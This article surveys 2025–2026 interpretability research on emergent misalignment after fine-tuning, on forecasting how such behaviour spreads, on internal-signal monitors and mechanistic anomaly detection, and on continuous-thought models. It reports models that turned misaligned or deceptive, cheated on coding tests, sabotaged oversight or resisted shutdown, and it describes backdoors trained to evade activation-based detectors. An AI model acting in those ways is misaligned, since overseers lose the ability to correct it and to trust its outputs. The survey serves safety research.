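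The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active than before, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Training with a larger share of bad examples produced misaligned answers.

Fine-tuning on bad advice weakens some features too. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature that lost the most activity is normally strongest at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every fine-tuned copy. Suppressing features of this kind in the original model had only a limited effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, while the persona features drive it.

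Persona vectors, which another team introduced in 2025, do not need a sparse autoencoder. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe how the team calculated them:

persona vector = average activation with an instruction to be evil − average activation with an instruction to be kind

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used a related method. They subtracted a fine-tuned model's activations on safe medical answers from its activations on unsafe ones, then added the difference to the original model's activations. The original model then gave unsafe answers on other subjects too, most often when they added the difference at a middle layer.

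Steering shows that a direction can cause the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning works mainly through that direction. The search also favours a persona explanation, because it keeps the features that produce bad behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) selected the final features manually, giving priority to those with labels such as toxic content or deceptive language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. When they used only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most. An investigator would have had a short list to read, but would still have needed the test questions to find out which features mattered.

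In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tagade, Zhou and colleagues argue that bad data damage the model's normal character rather than installing a coherent evil one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most models gave many different answers and often failed to name their true developer. Tagade and colleagues also showed the models pairs of summaries and asked which one they had written. After bad fine-tuning, accuracy usually fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

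In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing before fine-tuning them on the bad data. This reduced misalignment more consistently than other harmless training did. Self-recognition training was no better than ordinary correct data at repairing models that were already misaligned. The results suggest that a stable identity offers some protection, but they do not rule out the persona account, since OpenAI also found that bad advice weakens the assistant persona.

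### Forecasting which questions bring out the behaviour

Li and colleagues asked whether the original model's activations could show in advance where misalignment would appear. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and compared the activation at the end of each prompt with the average activation over the prompts in the fine-tuning data:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two activations

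The distance is 0 if the activations point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The researchers then fine-tuned the models and had another model score the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the prompts themselves do not explain the pattern.

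The figure makes forecasting look easier than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the best layer for each combination, although the pattern held across many layers. With the three advice datasets, but not the insecure code, the closest prompts tended to be open-ended ones, which leave more room for a harmful answer.

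Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness score by more than 50 points, and distance hardly predicted these changes. A direction that the researchers fitted to the scores did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but they needed answers from an already misaligned model to fit it.

Li and colleagues also used distance to argue against the persona explanation. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models either instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness.

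| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning gives a strong negative correlation in all four models. Prompting usually does not, though Olmo shows almost the same correlation when instructed to be evil. The results count against the idea that fine-tuning activates one persona equally on all prompts, but they are consistent with a persona that becomes stronger on prompts resembling the training data.

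An ablation gives better evidence against a single cause. Li and colleagues removed the misalignment direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rate fell from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. When they instead removed the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28 per cent. A monitor based on one of these directions could therefore fail on a model that became misaligned through training on different data.

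### Forecasting how far the behaviour spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to predict actual rates. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers in one field, and compared the rate of such answers there with the rate in other fields. The two rates fell close to a straight line after a standard conversion, in which a rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1:

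converted rate in the new field = a + b × converted rate in the training field

If a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers half the time would give unsafe answers in the new field about 31 per cent of the time. If its medical rate rose to 84 per cent, its rate in the new field would rise to about 54 per cent.

To test the line, the researchers fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. It typically explained 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 per cent in sycophantic ones. Some predictions were much worse, because one model's unsafe behaviour spread far less between certain fields than the others' did. A developer also needs earlier measurements in the new field to draw the line, so the method cannot predict behaviour in a field that nobody has tested.

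Lowering the learning rate or shortening training reduced how much the behaviour spread to other fields, but mostly because models also learned it less in the training field. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice even between models with the same rate of unsafe advice in the training field, once they had learned the behaviour well. It did not do this for sycophancy.

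In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effects of fine-tuning spread from one system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) to others. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every system prompt, and local personas tied to particular prompts. The effects of training should therefore spread widely if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes a local one.

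They fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins. For each model they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state under the default prompt. Prompts that moved them further led to narrower behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

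Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance deliberately. They trained a model with a "playful mentor" prompt to answer general web text as it would by default, which brought the two sets of activations closer together. When they later taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt, the cheating spread fully to other prompts. Without the earlier step, the cheating rate under the other prompts had been 18.5 percentage points lower. However, bringing the mentor prompt closer to other personas did not always broaden later behaviour in proportion to the distance.

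Zhao and colleagues warn that although distance predicts which training prompts will give narrower behaviour than others, it is not a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread. A developer could use it to decide which of two training prompts to check first, but not to claim that a behaviour will appear in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. The same limit applies to the correlations that Li and colleagues found.

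### Building a failure on purpose

In these experiments, researchers have to infer what the model might have learned before fine-tuning. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training the competing behaviours into a model themselves. They trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they carry the label "Distribution: A" and refuses when they carry the label "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, which shows which character the model is imitating.

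After this stage, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on questions labelled A only. The reward is

average reward = share of Alice × Alice's accuracy + share of Bob × Bob's accuracy

Bob always refuses these questions, so his accuracy is zero and the reward rises as Alice's share grows. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training had selected one existing behaviour over another, and the model had not lost the ability to answer.

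A more elaborate version used questions labelled with years. After training on 2025 questions, the model answered those better but still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 questions, and further training on 2026 questions did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would always see it do well on the latest training data but poorly on later tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues say that their models may not closely resemble natural failures. The experiment shows that rewarding good answers in one setting can remove them in another, if there are suitable behaviours to select from. It supports the persona account's idea that training can amplify something already present, but not the claim that this happened to GPT-4o.

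### Surprising to whom?

Surprise depends on what an observer expects, so Ye and colleagues defined it by whether other models could guess a change in behaviour from the training data. They searched automatically for datasets that look ordinary but cause such surprising changes outside the training subject. They found 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 examples, for eight behaviours. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

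They then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Because many datasets caused several, guessing would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, and a frontier language model 86 per cent. Part of the model's lead came from often choosing resistance to being shut down, which 67 per cent of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing, so the datasets contained signs of some behaviours that the researchers failed to predict.

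Ye and colleagues found the datasets using one small model, and 72 per cent of them had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. The share was 84 per cent among the datasets whose effects the other models could predict, but 53 per cent among the least predictable. The more surprising effects therefore seem to depend more on the particular model, so reading the data alone would not be enough to foresee them.

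The 2026 forecasts also addressed an easier problem than predicting the result that surprised researchers in 2025. Li and colleagues could predict which prompts would elicit misalignment because they already knew that fine-tuning on insecure code causes it. Their distance measure would not have predicted that the side effect would be malice rather than, for instance, careless spelling.

### From odd datasets to ordinary training

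Researchers can use a deliberately odd dataset to test causes by changing only the answers or the format. Li and colleagues kept the content of several datasets and changed only whether it appeared as advice or as code, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. But such experiments do not show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because ordinary data are more varied and contain a smaller share of errors. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

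More realistic training gave milder results. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on ordinary human writing caused broad misalignment only when the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

Side effects have occurred in commercial models. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and Zhao and colleagues cite an OpenAI chatbot that began mentioning goblins in unsuitable conversations after training had rewarded such language under a "nerdy" persona. These cases are too few to estimate how often such side effects occur.

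Developers can also look for side effects without first guessing what they are. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change, has a language model propose differences between the answers, and tests each proposal on new prompts. When the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personas, the method identified it in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. It also found unexpected changes after ordinary modifications, such as training a model on another model's written reasoning. The method can find only differences that appear in answers to the chosen prompts, so it would miss a behaviour that depends on an untested cue.

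## Tests of internal signals on shifted data

A developer could monitor a signal inside the running model instead of comparing answers, and distrust an answer when the signal looks wrong. Researchers find such signals on familiar data, where they can check the answers, but the signals can also fail on unfamiliar data, where developers need them most. In the parentheses models, for instance, a quarter of the sign-matching heads changed roles on unfamiliar strings.

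### Checking whether the usual computation took place

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which answers from the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right after they changed the wording or format of a task. They used five tasks. In the name task, the model reads that two people were working somewhere and one decided to give something away, and it has to name the other person. In the price task, it judges whether a price lies between two others. The other three tasks were to name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and obey an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books.

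The researchers changed each task in two ways that did not affect the rule for finding the answer, such as using a different currency symbol. They chose these changes because they made the model less accurate. On the name task, accuracy fell from 98 to 83 per cent when the names were of ancient Chinese poets, and to 71 per cent when the question was reworded.

Their two new methods start from an account of how the model solves the task. In the name task, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The researchers searched for directions in the activations that store this position. Copying only that part of the activation from one sentence into another should change the answer as the account predicts. They ran this search on familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly.

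Suppose the new sentence is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the library. Du Fu decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Li Bai", the first name. The first method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Take a familiar sentence with the answer in the other position, such as "Anna and Mark were working at the school. Anna decided to give a pen to", which the model correctly completes with "Mark".
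2. While the model processes that sentence, replace the part of the activation that holds the position with the same part from the Li Bai sentence.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Anna", the first name.
4. Repeat with other familiar sentences and calculate the share that give the expected answer.

A high share means the Li Bai sentence produced the usual signal for "first", so the model probably solved it in the usual way. A low share suggests that the model reached "Li Bai" in some other way, and the method predicts an error. But if the researchers infer the expected position from the model's own answer, they will miss cases where the model clearly computed the wrong position.

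The second method, value probing, takes less compute because it does not require repeated runs. The researchers train a classifier on familiar sentences to predict "first" or "second" from the same part of the activation. For a new sentence, the score is the probability the classifier gives the more likely value. A score of 0.98 means the position is clear, while 0.55 means the activation lies between the two values, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

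Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two signals that use no causal information. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other was an ordinary probe, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the last word of the prompt. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the measure also used for the parentheses forecasts. Here it is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5.

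The table shows one change for each task, with the score on familiar data followed by the score after the change. For confidence, it gives the best of the four versions tested.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
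| Countries, misleading examples | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in 8 of the 10 changed settings. The ordinary probe was the best or nearly the best method on the familiar versions of the price and Harry Potter tasks, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when those tasks changed. Scores on familiar data were often a poor guide to which method to use on changed data.

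A more detailed test on the country task shows that confidence can become misleading. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the score for confidence to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

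### How much does the causal role matter?

Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role in the model's answer are the most reliable predictors on unfamiliar data. Their scores support a weaker version of this claim. Value probing, which reads the causal variable, did worse than confidence in three of the five rows above. In the MMLU and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last word of the prompt, where the ordinary probe already reads, but its score still dropped to 0.69 and 0.65.

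They also found parts of early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these parts easily whether or not its final answer is right. A component that affects the answer is therefore not always useful for predicting errors. Attention patterns in the parentheses models could predict errors even though they didn't affect the answer in the expected direction.

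I think counterfactual simulation did well largely because it runs an experiment on the new input, testing whether the signal from that input still has its usual effect on the rest of the network. A probe applies a boundary learned from old inputs, which works only if the boundary still fits. The price task offers some support for this. After the currency changed, a probe trained on the causal variables scored 0.69, compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

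The method also depends on a good understanding of how the model does the task. For MMLU, which covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and the method predicted barely better than the model's confidence did. Each prediction also requires many runs, which takes a lot of compute, so they did not try the method on a 70-billion-parameter model. A developer could use it for a skill that researchers have already studied, but not to search for failures across everything a model does.

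### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to shifted data. If an item on the autoencoder's list really stands for a concept, a classifier that uses a few such items should depend less on accidental details of its training examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets, mostly using the open model Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

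For each dataset, they chose the autoencoder items whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared it with ordinary methods such as logistic regression on the raw activations. On familiar data, the autoencoder classifiers outperformed the ordinary methods on only about 2 per cent of the datasets. On average, the autoencoder classifiers also gave no improvement when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

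Eight of the datasets also had shifted versions, in which the researchers, for example, translated the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually held up better on these than the autoencoder classifiers did. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single autoencoder item scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the item was always less active than on the English, and it was not active on the French at all. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for the language of the training examples.

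To test whether irrelevant items caused the drop in scores, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the items by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the shifted score by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about entailment, far less than the scores had fallen. The scores fell mainly because even the relevant items did not respond to their concept in its new form.

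Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported another negative result in 2025. They found that sparse autoencoders did not help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples, a task closer to what a developer would want from a monitor.

One encouraging exception involved mislabelled data. Kantamneni and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models to check the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and estimated that about a quarter were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single autoencoder item agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. The item had formed without those labels, so their errors had not shaped it. This shows an advantage in handling bad labels, but doesn't test performance on unfamiliar inputs.

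### Detecting invented answers across languages

Hallucination detectors are meant to identify invented answers from a model's internal state. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether a detector trained in one language works in another. They asked six models 772 questions in English and Arabic, and also used a separate set of Arabic questions. For each answer, they measured how much the activations and attention changed from layer to layer, along with the probabilities of the generated words. They then trained a small neural network on these measurements to separate invented answers from sound ones.

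Even without a shift, the detectors were only moderately accurate. The best average AUC-ROC in English was 0.83, for the multilingual model Aya. On the separate Arabic set, Aya scored 0.80. Phi-4-mini scored only 0.57, even though its detector had trained on questions from that set.

Scores fell for every model when the language changed, but the signals still transferred for most models. Scores fell less for Aya and Phi-4-mini than for models built mainly for Arabic. When a detector trained on one Arabic question set was tested on the other, the result depended on which set it had trained on. Alansari and colleagues suggest that transfer between languages is easier when a model represents both languages similarly.

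The researchers also made detection easier by rescaling the measurements separately for each language, because word probabilities are generally lower in Arabic. They set the scale for the new language from the test answers themselves, which required no labels but did require a batch of answers known to be in that language. A developer can collect such a batch for Arabic, but not for a kind of input that nobody has anticipated.

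### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Researchers usually find a circuit by running a search on a set of examples. Different circuits can do the same task, so a slightly different set may produce a different circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the components that remain in the circuit despite such changes. For a circuit that recognises crocodiles, they start with 50 crocodile photographs and delete each one with 60 per cent probability, which leaves about 20. They run the search on the remaining photographs, then repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions.

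A component enters the circuit if the search selects it in more than 95 per cent of the runs, with a margin for statistical error. If the search leaves it out in more than 95 per cent, the method marks it as excluded. Any other component is undecided and also stays out of the circuit. For a digital watch circuit, the undecided components mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear alongside a watch.

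The procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9 per cent confidence, these decisions would stay the same after a limited number of additions, removals or replacements in the original set of examples. The number is

changes covered = log(1.5 − required share of runs) / log(probability of deletion)

rounded down. For the photographs, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. For some language tasks, the researchers deleted each of 100 prompts with a probability of 99 per cent, which leaves one prompt per run on average and extends the guarantee to as many as 59 changes.

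Each circuit was tested by switching off everything outside it and measuring accuracy. The table gives results for the image classifier ResNet-101, and for GPT-2 on the task of naming the person who receives something.

| Test inputs | Whole model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
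| New backgrounds, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Names, with distracting text | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Names, harder version with distracting text | 79% | 85% | 91% |

The rise from 7 to 94 per cent is much less impressive than it looks because the researchers tested each image circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent. The whole model has to recognise all the classes, and removing the components for the others makes crocodiles easier to identify. Anyone using these circuits to classify a picture would already need to know its class to pick the right circuit.

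The language results avoid this problem because the right name varies from prompt to prompt. This makes the improvement on the harder task, from 79 to 91 per cent, better evidence that unstable components reduce accuracy on shifted inputs. The size of the improvement is still somewhat optimistic, because Anani and colleagues report the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy on each test set, including the shifted ones. The tests also used GPT-2, which is a small and old model.

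The guarantee covers only changes to the examples used in the search, so the circuit may not work on a new kind of input, and the whole model may not rely on that circuit for such an input. If all 50 photographs show crocodiles on land, a component that detects dry ground could remain after every round of deletions.

### Is the conflict only about the choice of tasks?

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference between these results. Huang and colleagues did best on names and prices, where a short rule gives the right answer and earlier researchers had already worked out how models apply it. They also kept the rule the same and changed only its context, whereas the living-room item had to detect the concept itself in a different form. A signal should be more likely to keep working when the currency symbol changes than when the language changes.

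The way researchers select and use a signal matters as well as the task, because different signals gave different results on the same task. On the reworded name task, the ordinary probe scored 0.44, worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.65. Kantamneni and colleagues ran logistic regression and the autoencoder classifiers on the same shifted text, and logistic regression usually did better.

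Part of the difference may be that counterfactual simulation tests each new input, while probes and autoencoder classifiers rely on what they learned from earlier inputs. Measuring how much this matters would require running all three methods on the same shifted data. I expect counterfactual simulation to work better than the other two on tasks with a known rule, and to be of little use for vague concepts such as harmful intent.

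### Mechanistic anomaly detection

All these methods look for a signal that researchers have chosen in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection would instead flag any answer that a model produces through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal and nobody understands the process. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

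Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted examples, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief is about to replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A detector that picked up the change in reason could raise an alarm even if no one had anticipated the trick.

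Detecting when a model handles an input abnormally is different from detecting unusual inputs. As ARC points out, a model may handle a strange input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally. An ideal detector would therefore not flag unusual inputs that the model handles normally. ARC hoped to build one by finding a formal explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data, then checking whether that explanation also covers its behaviour on a new input. In its 2022 proposal, ARC acknowledged that no adequate definition of "explanation" existed yet.

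Researchers have meanwhile built simpler detectors from statistics. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues describe an early one. They ran the model on trusted examples and recorded a list of numbers for each, consisting of the outputs of probes at every layer. They then calculated the average list and how the numbers vary together. For a new input, the detector computes

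distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new list, μ is the average and Σ is a table of how the numbers vary together. An answer is suspicious if the distance is large. With a single number, this is just the distance from the average in standard deviations. With several, the detector can also notice an unusual combination. If two numbers normally rise and fall together, an input that makes one high and the other low will be far from the average, even if each number is ordinary by itself.

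A detector like this uses unusual activations as a sign of an unusual route, but either may occur without the other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this kind of detection requires knowing which mechanisms are active, while sparse autoencoders and similar tools identify only which features are active.

### Tests on "quirky" models

To test a detector, researchers need a model known to produce answers in two different ways. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a character like Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when a character like Bob appears. They trained the detectors on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

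In the original test, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues created 16 names of each kind and used different ones for the trusted examples and the test. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, in nearly every task, so some of the earlier success probably came from the names.

The table gives AUC-ROC scores for three kinds of question, averaged over the detectors and for the best one.

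| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The same city questions gave almost perfect detection in one model and almost none in the other, even though both models had learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on these questions. The best scores also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a developer with no examples of the anomaly could not tell which detector was best.

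Alice and Bob sometimes give the same answer, which allows a direct test of the central idea. On Mistral, a detector that applied the distance formula to activations scored 0.83 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.79 where they differ, so it did not depend on a visibly wrong answer. However, it may have detected the model's representation of a Bob-like character rather than the faulty calculation, and a natural failure might not involve such a representation.

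Detectors that used sparse autoencoder features performed almost the same as those that used raw activations. On Llama, both kinds had average scores between 0.73 and 0.74, and they succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

### Comparing errors instead of activations

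Detectors based on activations have another weakness, which is that someone can train a model or design an input so that harmful behaviour produces normal-looking activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters. After each change, they measure the model's error on some trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct. The score is

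average correlation between the error on the new input and the error on each trusted example

If the same parameters produce both answers, their errors should be correlated. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the new answer.

They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture. Across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, its average effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC-ROC score was at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors.

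Keenan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for this success. Normal testing would expose a backdoor that changed the model's ordinary answers, so a backdoor should depend mostly on directions in which the parameters can change without affecting those answers. The same argument might apply to a leftover circuit, which also has little visible effect on familiar inputs. But a leftover circuit forms by accident and may share more parameters with the normal computation, so success on backdoors is only indirect evidence that the method would work on leftover circuits.

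### False alarms on harmless novelty

A detector for released models has to avoid flagging inputs that are new but harmless. The quirky-model tests include some of these, since Alice's hard questions differ from her easy ones in difficulty and names. In one set of science questions, the correct answer also happened to be "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. On Mistral, the average detector scored 0.52 on this set, even though Alice's and Bob's activations were clearly separate. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the change in answers may be partly responsible. If a detector flags all the hard questions, it can't pick out Bob's. But detectors still did well with Mistral on the city questions, which had a similar change in answers.

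The method of Keenan and colleagues also flags unfamiliar kinds of photographs. They count this as a success because they want to detect such inputs, but a developer looking only for harmful behaviour would count many of these as false alarms. In one image model, unfamiliar, backdoored and deliberately misleading pictures formed separate clusters when the researchers compared how their errors varied, so developers might be able to sort the alarms after they occur. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

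AUC-ROC scores don't give a false-alarm rate, and even a low rate can be a problem when real anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal inputs. If 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, a million inputs will produce 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to check more than 500 alarms, on average, to find each real anomaly.

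Planted quirks and backdoors also make the two routes more distinct than they may be in an ordinary model. ARC suggested more natural tests in 2022. For example, a model writing a story may give a character a wrong answer because it lacks the information to answer correctly, or because it predicts that the character would get it wrong. A detector trained only on the first kind of mistake should flag the second, even if the text is identical.

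## Experiments on models that reason in vectors instead of words

People can study an ordinary language model through its written reasoning as well as its activations. A continuous-thought model does its intermediate steps in vectors, so even a long computation may leave no written reasoning. People therefore have to rely more on the model's internals to predict how it will handle an unfamiliar input.

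### How continuous thought works

An ordinary model uses the final activation of each pass only to choose the next word. Later passes can use attention to draw on the earlier layers, but the final activation itself goes no further. A continuous-thought model skips the choice of a word and uses the final activation as the next input. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, define this as

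zₖ = h(L, p − 1)

where zₖ is the k-th continuous thought, p is its position, and h(L, p − 1) is the activation after the last of the model's L layers at the position before it. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, six in most of the experiments below, and then answers in words.

The main attraction of reasoning in vectors is speed. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 on school arithmetic. A copy that reasoned in vectors used about 9 positions per problem, compared with 31 for a copy that wrote out its steps.

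Many models use the same table to turn words into vectors at the input and to score words at the output, which helps explain how a network can use its own output as an input. In these models, the top-scoring word is roughly the one whose vector points most nearly in the direction of the final activation. If the activation is close to that word's vector, feeding the activation back has almost the same effect as feeding back the word. Chang and colleagues found that continuous thought worked better in models with a shared table.

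COCONUT and CODI, the two most closely studied kinds of continuous-thought model, both learn from written solutions. Suppose a problem asks for the total time Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A COCONUT model first learns to write all three steps. Training then replaces the first step with one or more vectors, and the model learns to produce the other two steps and the answer. Later stages replace the second step and then the third, until the model uses only vectors between the question and the answer.

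CODI jointly trains a model to solve each problem both by writing out the steps and by reasoning in vectors. Training also makes the model's activations at one key token more similar across the two versions, so the vector version learns to reach a state similar to the written one. CODI passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back into the model.

Neither method specifies what each vector should contain. COCONUT's training measures errors only in the remaining words, so a vector that stores 30 and one that stores something else fit equally well if both lead to 70. CODI adds a constraint at the key token, but different sequences of vectors could still satisfy it.

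### Looped transformers and serial depth

A looped transformer also does more computation before it writes a word, by reusing its layers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layer applications. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Looping makes the computation deeper without adding parameters to store, though each extra loop takes about as much computing time as the same number of new layers.

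A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, producing one word after each set of loops. It doesn't pass a vector from the end of one word's computation to the start of the next, so the unreadable part of its reasoning has a fixed maximum length.

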